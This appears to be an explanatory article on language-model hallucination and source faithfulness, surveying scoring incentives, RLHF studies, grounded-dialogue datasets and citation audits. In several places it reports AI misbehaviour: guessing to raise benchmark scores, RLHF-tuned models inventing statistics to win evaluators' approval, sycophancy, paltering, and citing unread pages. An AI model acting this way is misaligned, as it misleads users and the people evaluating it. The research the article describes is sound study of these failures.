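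A language model can also make errors because it handles a question poorly, even when it has the facts it needs. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Language models receive that word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a better model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right without needing more facts.

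### Assumptions and objections

The assumption that training data is error-free makes the result stronger. Real data contains mistakes, which models can repeat, so actual error rates should be higher than the bound. Other assumptions limit what the result covers. The singleton theorem applies to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing one answer doesn't help with another. It doesn't apply to the language of a singer's lyrics, which is fairly easy to guess from where the singer grew up. The theorem also assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way and that training questions resemble users' questions, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. And it treats a biography with one wrong date as no better than one that is wrong throughout.

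Another objection concerns what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it said something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements into valid and invalid from the start. The bound would still hold if "valid" were defined as "supported by the document in the prompt", but it would then require training replies that never go beyond their documents, and real dialogue data often breaks that condition.

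Kalai and colleagues reject the claim, sometimes drawn from their work, that chatbots will always hallucinate. A program that answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated as a model of human writing, since people answer far more questions than that. The bound applies to base models, and post-training can move a model away from it. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that developers use for much of post-training. The theorem therefore explains where the errors come from but not why they persist after post-training.

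### What a guess is worth

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore raises its expected score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

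"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so "I don't know", which scores 0, is the better reply. At 75% confidence a guess also averages 0, because 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, and above that guessing scores better. In general, a guess with confidence c averages c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when c is greater than t. Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

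The rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both can answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and would guess the other 40 correctly 30% of the time.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong score | Score with a 3-point charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | −12 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests wouldn't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. Search doesn't remove the incentive either, because a guess can still raise the score when a search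 fails to find a clear answer.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar case but notes that the incentive to guess is stronger for multiple-choice questions. With four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average. An open question has so many possible answers that a blind guess earns almost nothing, so guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

A bigger weakness is that test scores affect behaviour only if developers train or select models to raise them. Kalai and colleagues argue for this link from incentives but don't test it experimentally. In some training the link is direct. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which any reply without the matching number earns zero. "I don't know" therefore always earns zero, while a guess has some chance of earning more. When developers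 only use scores to compare finished versions, the pressure to guess probably exists but is harder to measure.

Even the reformed rule rewards true answers whether or not the source supports them. A model that correctly recalls an album title gets the point even if the document it was given doesn't mention the album. The rule would discourage reckless guesses, but a grader would also have to check the source to reward grounding in it.

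### Training on human approval

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers then adjust the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. A reply that looks right to a hurried rater can score as well as a correct one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap in two tasks. For reading comprehension, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read in full in that time. For programming,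 ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and used small models with seven billion parameters.

The reading model was trained with RLHF using two alternative reward models. One had learned from judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests each.

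| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The evaluators were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes for both models on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. In an example about open-access journals, the tuned model backed a wrong answer with made-up statistics presented as quotations. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model before RLHF also invented evidence, but its evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found it less convincing. This is a problem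 for source grounding because the training had made false support look more like real support.

### A bug in the experiment

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it. Their ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that during RLHF on the reading task, the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, leaving the model without enough text to work out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether the story supported it.

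They then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%, which is chance. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern was fragile even when the stories were cut.

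This seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was a deliberate and realistic part of the design, but the paper doesn't mention this. However, the critics reran only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, and without human evaluators. They didn't rerun the programming task, where they found less severe truncation, affecting about a third of the prompts. They also don't question that people approved more of the wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained.

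Because the bug left out the story, the reward could only favour persuasive arguments. Accuracy rose by 23 points when the critics restored the story, but they did so for both the chatbot and the reward model at once, so the contribution of each is unknown. Still, a rater who approves a chatbot's answer without opening its sources is in much the same position as the reward model without the story.

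Later evidence for the broader worry is mixed in quality. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) presents Wen and colleagues' figures as a real-world demonstration of its theory but adds no new experiment, so the problems with those figures apply here too. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a new experiment in which, after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's replies, a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the same model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with technically true statements. The rise in unverified claims is the most direct sign that a model's replies can win more approval while becoming less well supported.

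A related failure reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which this preference in the data causes the model's behaviour to drift. Fluri and his colleagues accept that production systems have learned from users' feedback to mislead people. They doubt that feedback from paid annotators has the same effect, because a developer can instruct annotators and give them the necessary documents. Post-training has also reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so raters' approval can favour the truth when they already know it.

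### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can discourage guessing by giving "I don't know" a reward above zero. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.75. Guessing then earns more on average only when the model is over 75% confident, the same threshold as with the 3-point penalty for wrong answers. The model will keep guessing if the reward is too low, and will learn to decline questions it could have answered if it is too high.

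*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a range of rewards for declining to answer in reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, and worked best in larger models. Training a model on examples of "I don't know" first could also help, if applied carefully. The experiments included a standard set of mathematics problems, where a program can check every answer. Everyday conversation has no such check, so training there would still depend on someone's judgement of what is right.

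A model may also need to decline for different reasons. *I-CALM* (2026) separates questions that have a checkable answer the model lacks from questions that are unanswerable, unsupported or too vague. If a chatbot has learned the release date of *Wonderwall Music* in training, it should give the date when a user asks for it. If the user asks what date a document gives, and the document gives none, the chatbot should say so. A reward for factual accuracy trains the judgement needed for the first request but could make responses to the second worse, because the date learned in training is correct and would earn the reward even though it isn't in the document.

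Companies report progress on factual errors, but their reports can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper, reported that GPT-5 still hallucinated, but significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI published the model's best score at any effort setting, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). A best-case score is a poor guide to how often users will encounter errors at an ordinary setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also told Fortune that the system card, the technical report released with the model, did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations.

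In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination. In September it reported a less favorable result for Claude Mythos 5.1. When asked factual questions to be answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, the additional answers were right a little less than half the time. Scoring that didn't penalize wrong answers would have ranked Mythos 5.1 higher.

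## How faithful dialogue systems have been to their given sources

A chatbot can be factually correct and still misreport a document in its prompt. Researchers test for this by giving a system a passage and comparing its reply with the passage, a set-up they call knowledge-grounded dialogue. Much of the detailed evidence dates from 2018 to 2022 and comes mostly from small models trained to imitate human conversations, in which people usually strayed from the passages they were given.

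### Wizards and apprentices

In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) wanted chatbots that look things up in an encyclopedia instead of relying on what they have memorised. They knew of no public collection of conversations large enough to train such a chatbot, so they paired crowdworkers to chat, one as an apprentice curious about a topic and the other as a wizard who was supposed to know about it. The 1,365 topics included commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

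Before each reply, a search program showed the wizard about 61 sentences from Wikipedia, which the apprentice couldn't see. The wizard clicked on the most relevant sentence, or on "no sentence used", and then typed a reply. Wizards chose "no sentence used" only 6.2% of the time, so nearly every wizard reply in the collection's 22,311 conversations is linked to one Wikipedia sentence.

The link records the sentence the wizard had in mind, but the reply could still go beyond it. Dinan and colleagues had told wizards not to parrot the text and to make it fun and engaging. When an apprentice said she loved ice cream, for example, the wizard picked a sentence about bacon ice cream. The reply began "Me too" and remarked that there are some strange combinations before describing the bacon and egg custard.

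Dinan and colleagues then trained models to play the wizard and asked people to rate conversations with them from 1 to 5. On topics that had appeared in training, a model that wrote its own replies scored 2.92 with access to Wikipedia and 2.11 without it, while people scored 4.13. The replies from the model with access shared far more words with the topic's Wikipedia page than people's replies did (30.0 against 11.1 on a scale of 0 to 100).

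### Sorting the replies

Four years later, in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether hallucination comes from the models or from the conversations they are trained on. They compared wizards' replies with the Wikipedia sentences the wizards had chosen, excluding replies with no chosen sentence. They took their categories from the earlier BEGIN benchmark, and their idea of support resembles the "according to" test described earlier.

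| Category | What the reply contains | Example from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Only what the passage supports | The passage describes dragons as legendary creatures in many cultures' myths, and the wizard repeats this |
| Hallucination | Content that the passage doesn't support | The passage is about time-travel stories, and the wizard names a favourite Harry Potter film |
| Partial hallucination | Some supported content and some unsupported | The wizard agrees that romance can look impossible, then gives the passage's definition of love |
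| Generic | Nothing factual | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | Supported content that doesn't suit the conversation | An apprentice who can't find a job asks what the wizard does, and the wizard defines marketing |

Two students with a background in linguistics judged 62.0% of 200 replies to be hallucinated, 19.7% fully and 42.3% partially. Only 24.1% were both supported and cooperative. Four crowdworkers then judged 74.4% of 4,000 replies to be hallucinated. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, and the crowdworkers may have been stricter. The two students also found hallucination in two similar collections, in 66.5% of replies in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in Topical-Chat.

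Dziri and colleagues also labelled each reply's role in the conversation. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 50.9% of the hallucinations were disclosure, meaning that the wizard reported an opinion, a feeling or a personal experience. The share was 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. Wizards also often added facts that were not in the passage, some true and some false.

### Models that strayed further than people

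The same two students judged replies from three models that Dziri and colleagues had trained on these conversations. The first was GPT-2. The second, DoHA, processed the passage and the conversation separately so that neither would outweigh the other. The third, CTRL, was a version of GPT-2 designed to reduce hallucination. The results for Wizard of Wikipedia were as follows.

| Who wrote the reply | Fully hallucinated | Partially hallucinated | All hallucinated | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
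|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the hallucination in their training data. The evidence is good for GPT-2, which hallucinated 19 points more often than people, but weaker for DoHA, whose 6.5-point excess could be due to chance with samples of 200. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the human replies came from the training set and the models' replies came from the test set.

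One likely cause of amplification is the way programs pick tokens. Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Neural Path Hunter* with GPT-2 on another collection of conversations, judging 300 replies for each method. Hallucinations appeared in 21% of replies when the program always picked the most likely token, and in 40% when it picked at random from the 20 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities. The random method did, however, produce fewer generic replies. The three models in the table used a random method too, though a more cautious one.

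### Faithful replies that ignored the user

CTRL hallucinated much less often than people did, but 42.0% of its replies were supported but uncooperative. Most of these copied much or all of the passage without adapting it to the conversation. CTRL's share of hallucinated replies was 45 percentage points lower than GPT-2's, but its share of replies that were both supported and cooperative was only 8 points higher. People wrote slightly more supported and cooperative replies than CTRL did.

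CTRL's behaviour follows from its training. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, developed the method because so much of Wizard of Wikipedia was chat. By their count, 44% of wizards' replies in the training set used the first person, and a classifier judged that only 23% followed from the passage. Discarding the rest would have left too little data. They instead put three labels in front of every training example, so that the model could learn to tell the styles apart. The labels recorded whether the reply used "I" or similar words, whether the classifier thought it followed from the passage, and whether its lexical precision was high, medium or low:

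lexical precision = words in the reply that also occur in the passage / all words in the reply

When the trained model talks to a user, the program always gives it the labels that call for a reply with no first person, high precision and support from the source. Human raters scored 100 replies from each version of Google's T5 model on a scale of 1 to 5. With the labels, average faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64, while relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66.

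A response can score high on lexical precision by copying words from its source and still make a false claim. In one test, a user asked whether the boxer George Foreman had invented the grill that bears his name. According to the passage, the idea came from Michael Boehm. GPT-2 with the labels answered "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Six of those ten words are in the passage, so the precision is 0.6, above the wizards' average of 0.43. In another test, a user said that a poor sense of balance made even riding a bike hard. The model replied that people also use unicycles in activities like mountain biking, which was faithful to the passage but didn't help the user.

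Rashkin and colleagues measured a small loss of relevance, while the later audit found a large increase in uncooperative replies. The audit used its own reimplementation of the method, on GPT-2 instead of T5, and it sorted replies into categories, which is a coarser measure than an average on a five-point scale. The choice of model is probably not the main reason for the difference, because when some of the same researchers later applied the method to T5, raters also found its faithful replies much less cooperative than those of plain T5 (1.97 against 2.97 out of 4).

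### Is the measure too strict?

The 62% measures how often replies went beyond the passage, not how often they were false. Annotators had to mark any fact, opinion or feeling that the passage didn't support, even if the reply was on the same topic. When an apprentice mentioned being a lifeguard, for example, a wizard answered "I'm impressed!", which misled nobody but couldn't be supported by any passage about lifeguards. A wizard who correctly added a date from memory would also have counted as hallucinating. Dziri and colleagues did not report how many of the added facts were true.

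The strict rule is useful for training, because a model that learns from these conversations can't tell a date the wizard knew from one the wizard guessed. It learns that good replies contain details from outside the passage, and adds some of its own. A personal remark can also become false when a program imitates it, since the wizard who claimed to love ice cream may well have loved it.

For open-domain talk, though, a single percentage is too coarse. If about half of all hallucinated replies were disclosure, then roughly 30% of the wizards' replies were hallucinated in some other way, mainly by adding facts, and those replies matter more to a user who wants to learn something. With the labels that Dziri and colleagues added, researchers can report opinions and facts separately. The strict rule suits a chatbot meant to tell users what a document contains, because even a true addition would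 misrepresent the document.

### Rewriting the conversations

If the training data causes much of the unfaithfulness, one remedy is to correct it. For *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers edit 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. They replaced unsupported content with content from the source passage, in their own words, and had the wizard admit ignorance when the passage didn't answer a question. They changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. To keep the conversations coherent, they also changed 28.1% of the apprentices' turns.

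The new wizard also had to speak as a bot. In one conversation, the apprentice is afraid of sharks and asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard claims to love surfing, but the edited one says it can't surf because it is a virtual bot, sympathises about the sharks, and explains how a surfer rides a wave towards the shore. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, whereas the same researchers put the figure for the original conversations at 20.9%.

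They then trained T5 on each version and asked people to judge 200 replies from each model. Hallucinated replies fell from 55.8% to 23.2%. The best model, at 19.9%, was also trained to distinguish faithful replies from corrupted ones, which the researchers made by, for example, swapping names or verbs in the passage. The faithful replies' average score for cooperativeness, on a scale of 1 to 4, rose from 2.97 to 3.63. FaithDial therefore largely avoided CTRL's trade-off, probably because its examples show how to be faithful and still respond to the other person.

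Only 5.6% of the edited replies contained hallucinations, but a model trained on them hallucinated about four times as often, so it still amplified the hallucinations in the cleaner data. The trade-off returned on Topical-Chat, whose passages come from Reddit and news articles as well as Wikipedia. Training on FaithDial instead of Topical-Chat reduced hallucinated replies on that dataset from 71.4% to 41.0%, but cooperativeness fell from 3.53 to 3.07 and the replies became less engaging.

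Automatic scoring greatly underestimated how often the best model hallucinated. A classifier trained on the original and edited replies put the rate at 1.4%, while human judges put it at 19.9%. Human judges also found that the best model responded appropriately to 83.2% of the questions that the passage couldn't answer, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original conversations with a method for ignoring bad examples.

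### Correcting names against a knowledge graph

Other researchers kept the training data unchanged and corrected the model's replies afterwards. Neural Path Hunter does this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact in three parts, such as ⟨*The BFG*, written by, Roald Dahl⟩. A detector first flags names in the reply that the graph doesn't seem to support. The program blanks them out, uses the rest of the conversation to work out what kind of name is missing, and searches the nearby part of the graph for the best match. In one example, GPT-2 had credited Dahl with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, and the program replaced these with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

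Dziri and colleagues had people judge 200 of GPT-2's replies before and after a program corrected them. The share with hallucinations fell from 97.5% to 56.5%, and the fluency score fell from 92.5% to 88.5%. The initial hallucination rate was high because the sample contained only replies that a detector had already flagged. In a separate test, the detector found 61% of the hallucinated content. If it finds about 60% of hallucinations and the program fixes about 40% of those, the method removes only about a quarter of all hallucinations.

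In *RHO (ρ)*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a system that combines its representation of each name with information from the graph and writes several candidate replies. A second model then searches the graph for a path from the conversation to each reply, and the system keeps the reply for which this works best. Human judges found about 33% fewer hallucinations than with the previous best method, which used Neural Path Hunter.

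Both systems need a graph that covers the conversation. This is feasible for films and books, where many questions are about who wrote or directed what, but much harder when users can ask about anything. Such a graph also contains little about why a novel is worth reading.

### Retrieval and false content

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the model the right passage or facts. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) had the system find its own sources by searching all of Wikipedia. They started with BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, and trained versions that retrieved either 5 or 25 documents before replying. Researchers from their lab then judged 100 replies from each version, on topics that hadn't appeared in training.

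| System | Documents retrieved | Replies with false content | Engaging replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| BART with the best retrieval method | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| The same method | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

Without retrieval, BART generated a reply to a fan of the French footballer Thierry Henry in which Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, it gave the correct year, 1977. Retrieving more documents made the system less accurate, perhaps because it mixed up facts from different ones. Engagement fell modestly, which Shuster and colleagues attribute to some models sticking too closely to what they had retrieved.

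These figures count only false content, so the 7.9% isn't comparable with GPT-2's 81.2% in the earlier table. When asked about Elvis Presley, the retrieval system replied that it really liked "Heartbreak Hotel", which came out in 1956. Shuster and colleagues had no objection to this reply, since the date is right. Under Dziri and colleagues' rules, it would be at least a partial hallucination, because no passage supports the claim to like the song. Retrieval clearly reduced factual errors, but this experiment doesn't establish how often the replies went beyond the retrieved documents in other ways.

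### LaMDA's drafts and searches

LaMDA, which Google described in January 2022, combined retrieval with a narrower definition of what needs support. Thoppilan and colleagues told annotators to ignore claims that the model made as an improvised persona, such as "I baked three cakes last week". They also treated a claim as common knowledge if three crowdworkers all knew it to be true, so the system didn't have to look it up. Under these rules, the remark about liking "Heartbreak Hotel" would need no source, but the release date would need one unless all three crowdworkers knew it.

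LaMDA wrote a draft before it searched. In one conversation, a user asked what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft praised them and added that Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró. The dates make this plausible-sounding claim doubtful, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA then searched for the two names together. It found nothing to support the claim, but found a gallery page describing Gascoigne's earlier work in Japanese flower arrangement. The final reply dropped Miró, mentioned the flower arrangement and linked to the page.

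At each step the model either issued another search query, up to a limit of four in this example, or replied to the user. Known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world. The model gave a web address in 65% of the cases that called for one. Crowdworkers with the same search tools did considerably better.

Any authoritative source could count as support in LaMDA's 73.2% score, so the score doesn't measure faithfulness to a given passage. LaMDA's definition fits open-domain conversation better than the strict rule does, because friendly remarks don't lower the score. However, an invented personal history doesn't lower it either.

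### From research chatbots to assistants

ChatGPT's arrival changed which systems mattered. Ji and colleagues noted that it still hallucinated, especially by adding content that was hard to verify, and that OpenAI was using huge amounts of human feedback to correct its errors. Training on this feedback differs from training a model to imitate crowdworkers' conversations, and current assistants run on far more capable models than GPT-2 or BART.

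The rates from 2018 to 2022 are therefore poor estimates of how often a current assistant makes claims that its source document doesn't support. An evaluator could still give an assistant the Wizard of Wikipedia passages and sort its replies into the same five categories. The evaluator would need to count uncooperative replies as well as hallucinated ones, because a program that simply copied each passage back to the user would never hallucinate. Many assistants now also search the web for their own sources, so the user has to open a link to check a reply against its source.

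## Citations that do not support the answer

An assistant with web search can put a link beside a claim that the linked page doesn't support, and the reader can't tell without opening the page.

### How an answer gets its links

In web search, the model starts by writing a query. The search engine returns a list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). The model can then search again, open a page to get its full text, or start answering. Along with the answer, it produces references to some of the results, which the user sees as links. The model can link to a page without having opened it.

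Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, give an example from GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. They told it that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model searched PayPal's website once, got 18 results, opened none of them, and answered yes with a link to an out-of-date article on the site. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March.

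A cited source may also not exist, like the court opinions that ChatGPT made up for two lawyers in 2023. Search makes this rarer because the links come from a list of real pages. A real source may not mention the claim at all, or it may support only half of the sentence. A reader who finds that half and stops there will probably believe the rest too. Even a page that supports the whole answer may be a poor authority, such as a personal blog cited on the side effects of a drug.

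### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well an answer's citations support it. Citation recall is the share of statements that have full support:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements about the outside world

Citation precision is the share of citations that do their job:

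citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their sentence. P is the number that support only part of their sentence, but it includes them only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does. This way, a system doesn't lose points for combining two sources.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about George Harrison's first album in five sentences, citing three invented pages called A, B and C.

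| Sentence | Pages cited | What they support | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "*Wonderwall Music* was George Harrison's first solo album." | A | All of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "It was the soundtrack to the film *Wonderwall* and came out in November 1968." | A, B | A has the date, B has the soundtrack | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| "Harrison recorded part of it in Bombay." | C | Nothing, as C covers only his later albums | No | 0 of 1 |
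| "Jane Birkin appeared in the film." | None | Nothing | No | None cited |
| "Joe Massot directed the film, which had its premiere at Cannes." | B | Only the director | No | 0 of 1 |

Two of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. Of the five citations, one fully supports a sentence alone (F = 1) and two together support another (P = 2), so precision is 3/5, or 60%. The citation in the last sentence supports part of it, but doesn't count because no citation supports the claim about the premiere.

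All five sentences are true, so neither recall nor precision measures factuality. Each is also easy to raise by making something else worse. A chatbot that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and low precision, and one that gave only the first sentence would score 100% on both while leaving out most of the answer.

Liu and colleagues counted nearly every sentence as needing a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempted questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself. Their rule was stricter than the one Google used for LaMDA, which also exempted common knowledge. Annotators used Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test to decide whether a source supported a sentence.

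### The first large audit

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote their own answers. The questions included old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four trained annotators rated how fluent and useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5, before comparing it with the pages it cited.

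| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.59 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.48 | 4.50 |

On average, about half the sentences lacked full support, and a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. YouChat's answers were the most fluent and seemed the most useful, but only one in nine of its sentences had full support. Without YouChat, the average recall would be 65% instead of 51.5%.

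Recall also varied by question type, at 63.4% for Google searches that had a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% for the All Souls questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that when no page answers a question directly, the system writes an answer anyway and has nothing to cite for it.

Their most quoted result is a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. They conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. But the correlation is computed from only four points, one per system, and the usefulness ratings span only 0.28 of a point. It also compares whole systems, so it can't show whether a Perplexity user would prefer Perplexity's badly cited answers to its well cited ones.

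Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to copying. A web page nearly always supports a sentence copied from it, but the sentence may not answer the question. When they asked the systems whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, the search results were mostly about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied from those results, so its citations were accurate but its answer was irrelevant. The CTRL model had much the same problem when it repeated its passage without responding to the user.

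Copying is a plausible reason for Bing Chat's first place in precision, but there is little evidence that it explains the general pattern. On a measure of shared wording, Bing Chat's supported sentences scored 44.1 against their sources, while those of the other three systems scored between 22.3 and 30.0. Among those three, however, Perplexity copied the least and had the highest precision.

### A judge that reads the source

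By 2026 assistants were much better at finding pages, and simple questions could no longer be used to distinguish between them. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out that GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a popular factual test, and that about 3% of the test's own answers were probably wrong. Their benchmark, published in February, has 950 harder opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

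Each question starts a conversation in which another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so the assistant replies three times. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

A chain of programs then checks the answers.

1. A language model picks out individual claims that come with a reference.
2. For each claim, a model searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
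3. The program downloads the full text, including PDF files, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A model decides whether the reference is real and correctly described, and whether the source supports all of the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Step 3 matters because a claim can match a paper's title and abstract and still misreport its contents. One claim in the study was that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The reference was correct, but the SimpleQA paper stresses that its answers should not change over time. SAFE, an earlier checking method, looks only at search snippets, which may not include the sentence needed to check the claim.

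Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten answers by hand. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The program agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The sample is small and covers only research questions, and the program's error rate of about 12% is large enough to matter when two assistants have similar scores.

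Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode had a rate of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. These averages combine two units, because in programming the judge marked a whole answer as a hallucination if it installed, imported or called something that didn't exist. In programming, search did not lower the rate for Opus 4.5 (29.0% with, 25.7% without), but it halved the rate for GPT-5.2.

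For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported bad references and unsupported content separately.

| Model | Bad reference | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

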